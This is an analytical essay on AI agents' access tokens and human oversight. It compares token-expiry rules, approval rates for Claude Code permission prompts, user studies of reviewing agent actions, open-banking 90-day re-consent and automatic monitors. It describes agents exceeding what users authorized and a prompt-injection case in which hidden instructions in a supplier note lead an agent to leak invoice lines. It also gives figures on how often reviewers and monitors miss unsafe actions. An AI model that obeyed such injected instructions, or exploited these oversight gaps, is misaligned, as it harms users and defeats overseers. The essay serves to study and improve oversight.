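Some agent protocols don't require short-lived access tokens. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) compares three protocols through which agents exchange messages and tasks. It found that A2A doesn't enforce token expiry, and that the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) recommends short-lived tokens but leaves enforcement optional. CORAL, which handles payments on a blockchain, gives its tokens a default life of 24 hours, although some session identifiers may keep working after a timeout unless someone revokes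 them.

The evidence for these verdicts is weaker than the study's experimental evidence. Louck and colleagues based their assessment of A2A on published research, and they classed CORAL's token-lifetime weakness as theoretical because they didn't test it. They also assessed the lifetime of individual tokens, so a protocol could do well on this measure and still allow unlimited renewal.

In their survey of always-on agents, Ding and colleagues found almost no work on retiring a token when its authority lapses, or on tracing which credential allowed which outside action. Questions of authority came up in only 72 of the 435 works they coded. They attribute the gap to researchers treating credentials as configuration that a developer sets once, although credentials need managing from issue to retirement.

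Ding and colleagues describe their collection as a map of a defined area, not a census. They searched databases of research papers, so they largely missed protocol drafts such as McGuinness's, which do try to end tokens along with the task. The finding is therefore good evidence that researchers have neglected the problem, but only weak evidence of what providers do. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that leftover permission causes harm. It found that approvals persisting across tasks raised the success rate of attacks on agents by up to 35.1 percentage points.

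### Measurements that would settle the dispute

The most useful missing figure is how long refresh tokens stay valid after agents finish. The invoice agent's token stays valid for 87 days after three days of work. Authorization servers record every renewal, revocation and expiry, and the agent's software records when the job ended, so a provider could combine the two and publish the typical gap. If most agents revoked their tokens within an hour of finishing, the 87-day case would be a rare mistake. If the typical gap were weeks, most of a refresh token's life would come after the agent had finished, when reuse detection can't work.

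Customers can't easily measure this themselves. *Refresh Tokens* explains that authorization servers deliberately don't tell the client when a refresh token expires, on the grounds that the client could do nothing with the date. But an unattended agent could use it to warn its owner or to revoke a token that would outlast the job. Under Watson's (2026) draft, *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration*, which an IETF working group has taken up, the server's reply would include the expiry of both the refresh token and the user's authorization (IETF, 2026).

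Reports of thefts could also record whether the thief took an access token or a refresh token, whether the legitimate software was still renewing, and what finally ended the access. The Drift investigators documented what ended it. With a few dozen such reports, researchers could estimate how often the one-hour limit determines how long a thief has access and how often the ceiling does.

Providers with reuse detection could publish how many alarms were thefts and how many came from legitimate sub-agents refreshing at the same moment. If nearly all the alarms were false, customers would have good reason to ask for longer grace periods, though these would also give thieves more time to use stolen tokens.

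When an agent goes wrong, it matters how long someone takes to cancel its access after its first unwanted action, and how long its token keeps working after that. A company could measure both delays with drills in which a test agent starts misbehaving at a random hour on a harmless copy of the accounts. Giving half the test agents five-minute tokens and the other half one-hour tokens would show how much of the total delay comes from the token.

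The other figure is how often an authorization server refuses a renewal because it detected a reason itself, such as a changed program or a finished task, when nobody had already canceled the access. If that almost never happens, hourly renewal only limits how long the agent keeps its access after a person decides to cancel it, and someone still has to make that decision.

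## Do repeated approvals by people amount to oversight?

The simplest way to get that decision regularly is to ask a person for it at set intervals. Under the 12-hour check-in described earlier, the invoice agent loses its access unless the finance manager renews it. Supporters of check-ins have in mind agents that nobody would otherwise stop, such as a scheduled agent whose owner has changed jobs, or the invoice agent after the auditors have taken over.

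Critics answer that owners rarely let access lapse. They approve out of habit or give the agent broader access so that it stops asking. The company then has a record of five approvals in three days from a manager who may never have looked at the corrections. Surapani and colleagues expect human authority to also include the ability to see what an agent did with its access and contest the result afterward.

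### How often people say yes

The best data comes from coding agents, which ask for permission far more often than the invoice agent would. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Neither post gives the number of prompts its figure is based on.

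A high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve out of habit, since a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% of them were harmless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they don't say yes to everything. But people have more reasons to reject a plan than a command, since a plan can be disappointing without being dangerous.

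Anthropic's controlled test is better evidence. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a model that checks each action in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

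Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue therefore explains part of the failure, but even early in a session testers missed about five in six dangerous commands.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a destructive command had run. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic, which published the study, also had an interest in the result because it was making automatic review the default at the time.

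The 17% figure fits the manager's case better, because she would answer five check-ins over three days, not 50 prompts in an afternoon. If the agent starts posting false corrections before the first check-in, and she has a 17% chance of noticing at each one, she has about a 61% chance of noticing by the last, at 9 p.m. on Wednesday. The true figure is probably lower, because someone who misses a problem once is likely to miss it again in an identical request.

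### Granting more access to stop the questions

In Anthropic's February figures, reported by the news site The Decoder, new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. That share passes 40% by the time they have had about 750 sessions. The figures cover interactive use by people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Anthropic cautions that manual approval was the default, so some users may only have been changing the setting to match a preference they already had.

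Experienced users interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that they have stopped approving each step and now intervene when something goes wrong. That can be a sensible way to supervise an agent during the day, but it doesn't work when the agent runs while its owner is asleep.

Many people change their settings to avoid the questions. By June 2026, 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers nearly equivalent, such as permission to run any Python program. The share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

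*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) connects this behavior to damage. It covers 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge, such as a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which doesn't show what the script does. These reports can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong, because nobody files a report when it goes well.

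Spark users reacted in much the same way when they answered Hadoop's seven-day limit with keytabs.

### When people have time to look

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 US adults from outside the software industry. Their only task was to supervise, whereas coding agents interrupt people who are busy with something else. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the day's tasks, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

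One group decided on every action and approved 40% of the requests that went beyond the tasks. A second group saw only the 10 actions that a model had escalated. These included all 7 requests that went beyond the tasks, and the group approved 46% of those. Filtering out routine requests didn't make people noticeably stricter about the rest.

A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then approved 67% of the resulting requests that went beyond the tasks.

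Yan's participants were selective. The first group allowed 94% of the required actions and stopped 60% of the others, in a session of about 11 minutes with no real money or data involved. Some approvals may not have been mistakes. For example, 88% of that group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would welcome. The third group's 67% is the least certain figure, because its members saw only the actions they had asked to see and Yan added participants to that group after random assignment had ended.

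Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether better information improves decisions. In one of their scenarios, a user wants an agent to match up supplier invoices but give the outside auditor only the totals. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies individual invoice lines into a file named `report.csv`. It then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the request itself doesn't reveal the problem.

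Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
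| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the instructions and the history. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but the adjusted difference from the plain log ranged from about 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. For violations that depended on several earlier steps, reviewers gave 7 unsafe approvals out of 30 with each display.

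Hossain and colleagues recruited unpaid volunteers through social media and didn't register their analysis in advance. Half of the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, whereas an agent's owner might see hundreds of harmless renewals before a bad one. The researchers expect habit to be a bigger danger in that situation.

More effort doesn't reliably produce a better review. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing coding agents ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, even though their success at finding defects varied widely. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which reports three user studies, found that people missed small but important errors when they read an agent's list of steps.

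### Ninety-day renewal in open banking

These studies lasted minutes or hours. The largest real-world test of periodic renewal comes from open banking, in which customers let outside apps read their bank accounts. These apps can show all of a customer's accounts in one place or track a small business's cash, and they keep collecting data when the customer isn't using them.

European rules that took full effect in September 2019 required customers to prove their identity to the bank with two security credentials when they first connected an app, and again at least every 90 days. If a customer didn't do this, the app lost access. The UK kept the rule after leaving the EU.

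In January 2021, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) described the problems with repeated sign-ins in a consultation paper, *Changes to the SCA-RTS*. A customer with accounts at several banks had to sign in again with each one. One provider was losing over 40% of its customers, although almost all of them were satisfied with the service. The FCA also warned that when a connection lapsed, people and small businesses could make decisions based on out-of-date figures.

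The final version of the FCA's *Changes to the SCA-RTS* (November 2021) cites a trade association's finding that between 35% and 87% of customers stopped using the services because of re-authentication. Finextra, a financial technology news site, reports another FCA figure, also from a trade association, of about 20 to 40% at the 90-day mark. If 20 to 40% of customers dropped out at each of four renewals, 13 to 41% would remain after a year. Real losses would probably slow, since the least committed customers would leave first.

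All these figures came from companies that wanted the rule changed, and they don't separate customers who were put off from those who no longer wanted the app. The FCA said in its *Regulator Assessment* (2021) that it knew of no data for predicting how much the change would reduce the losses.

The FCA separated re-authentication from re-consent. Customers still prove their identity to the bank when they first connect an app. After that, the app's provider has to ask every 90 days whether they still agree, and must disconnect if they don't confirm. Finextra describes the new question as a simple yes or no. The FCA kept the question to protect inactive customers, whose data would otherwise keep flowing to apps they had forgotten. Banks could choose whether to drop the repeated sign-in, as Hogan Lovells' *SCA-RTS* explains, so some customers may still have faced both the sign-in and the question.

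The EU kept the requirement that people sign in with their bank to renew an app's access, and in 2023 it lengthened the interval between sign-ins from 90 to 180 days. This halves the number of interruptions, but an app the user has forgotten can keep its access for twice as long.

Open banking is a good comparison for agents that run on a schedule for months, because both depend on several services with separate sign-ins and work when nobody is watching. It fits the invoice agent less well, because that agent finishes 87 days before a 90-day renewal would be due. A lost connection also does more harm when the software is changing records as well as reading them, because it may leave the accounts half corrected.

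The FCA's reason for dropping the identity check applies only partly to AI agents. The regulator saw little risk of unauthorized access, in part because providers must present a certificate to the bank. A company-hosted agent with its own key can prove its identity in a similar way, but most coding agents on laptops can't.

Having the provider ask also has a drawback. The provider loses a customer when the person says no, so it has a reason to make yes the easy choice. For agents, it would be better if the authorization server asked instead of the agent's vendor.

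### Stopping an unwanted agent and catching a harmful one

A check-in can end an agent that nobody wants any more, and it can reveal that an agent is doing harm. These two uses require different things from the owner.

When an agent's access depends on repeated approval, ending an unwanted agent requires very little from people. If the owner has left the company, nobody answers the renewal request and the access lapses. If the manager is still there and knows that the auditors have taken over the job, she only has to recognize it to refuse, so the request should name the job.

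The open-banking figures support the claim that a lapse ends access on a large scale without any review. They also show that lapses disconnected many customers who were happy with the service. No FCA figure shows how many of the lapsed connections were unwanted, so the benefit of ending unwanted access is plausible but unmeasured.

To detect harm, the owner has to look at what the agent has done and recognize the fault. People often fail to do this when they see only a bare request for approval. Anthropic's testers caught 14% of dangerous commands, and Hossain and colleagues' volunteers caught 45% of unsafe requests with the short description. Even with the best display, the volunteers missed about a quarter, in a study where half the requests were unsafe. Open banking provides no evidence on this point because the regulators counted lost customers, not harmful apps that customers caught.

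The critics are therefore right about detection, though the supporters are probably right about forgotten agents. The evidence doesn't support counting the manager's five clicks as oversight of the corrections.

Asking a person for approval every day or week is enough to end forgotten agents, but a harmful agent can do a lot of damage in a day, so automatic checks are better suited to catching it. Hossain and colleagues' monitor, which compared each action with the user's instructions, cut completed violations from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks on one agent and from 58 to 7 on another. Each agent also completed four fewer of 120 harmless tasks with the monitor.

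Automatic reviewers miss things too. Anthropic found that its reviewer let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had done more than the user authorized. The company doesn't recommend it as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems. If the reviewer blocks an unattended agent three times in a row, or 20 times in total, the software shuts the agent down because there is nobody to ask. For the invoice agent, this would use the manager's attention better than a scheduled question, since she would be notified only when something had gone wrong.

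### What a renewal request would have to show

Hossain and colleagues' display repeats the user's original restriction word for word, shows the exact action, states its combined effect and marks missing evidence as missing. A renewal request covers hours of work instead of one action, so it would need more. For the invoice agent, it would have to show:

- the task and its limits in the words the manager approved on Monday, with the end date;
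- what the agent has done since her last approval, including the number, total value and largest of its corrections, and whom it has emailed;
- any effect that conflicts with her limits, such as individual invoice lines in a file meant for the auditor;
- a random sample of corrections that she can open alongside the original invoices;
- anything the record doesn't cover, such as a service that returned no log;
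- what will happen to half-finished work if she refuses or doesn't answer.

The second and third items have to come from the services' own records, since a hijacked agent could leave out its false corrections.

The agent processes about 67 invoices in 12 hours. Checking every one would take the manager 37 minutes at the 33 seconds per decision that reviewers took with the best display. Checking ten chosen at random would take five and a half minutes. If seven of the 67 corrections were false, that sample would include at least one of them about 70% of the time, though she would still have to recognize it. The check-in should come while she is at her desk, because even the smaller review takes several minutes.

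### An experiment to settle it

No study described here followed owners of real long-running agents through repeated renewals. A company with many scheduled agents could run such a study by randomly assigning the agents' owners to three groups. The first would have only a fixed end date for access. The second would get a daily yes-or-no question, with access ending if they didn't answer. The third would get the same question with the full report.

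The researchers would then introduce two kinds of event. For some agents, the owner would get an ordinary email saying the work was no longer needed. Other agents would start posting false entries to a copy of the accounts. The faults should be rare, because people behave differently when half the requests are bad. Owners would know they were in a study, as Anthropic's testers did, but not what it measured.

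Four results matter: how long unwanted agents keep their access, what share of faults owners catch, how many useful jobs stop because nobody answered, and how many owners switch to a permanent credential or automatic approval. The last would show whether check-ins lead people to choose less safe options.

The study would have to be large. To have the usual 80% chance of telling a 14% detection rate from a 28% one, each of the two groups that get questions would need about 140 faults. If one renewal in 20 contained a fault, each group would need 2,800 renewals, or 280 owners answering once a day for ten working days.

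If the bare question led people to shut down unwanted agents as quickly as the full report did, but to catch few faults, companies should keep it to clear out old access and detect harm by other means. If people given the full report caught many more faults and didn't switch to permanent credentials, a check-in with that report could fairly count as oversight.
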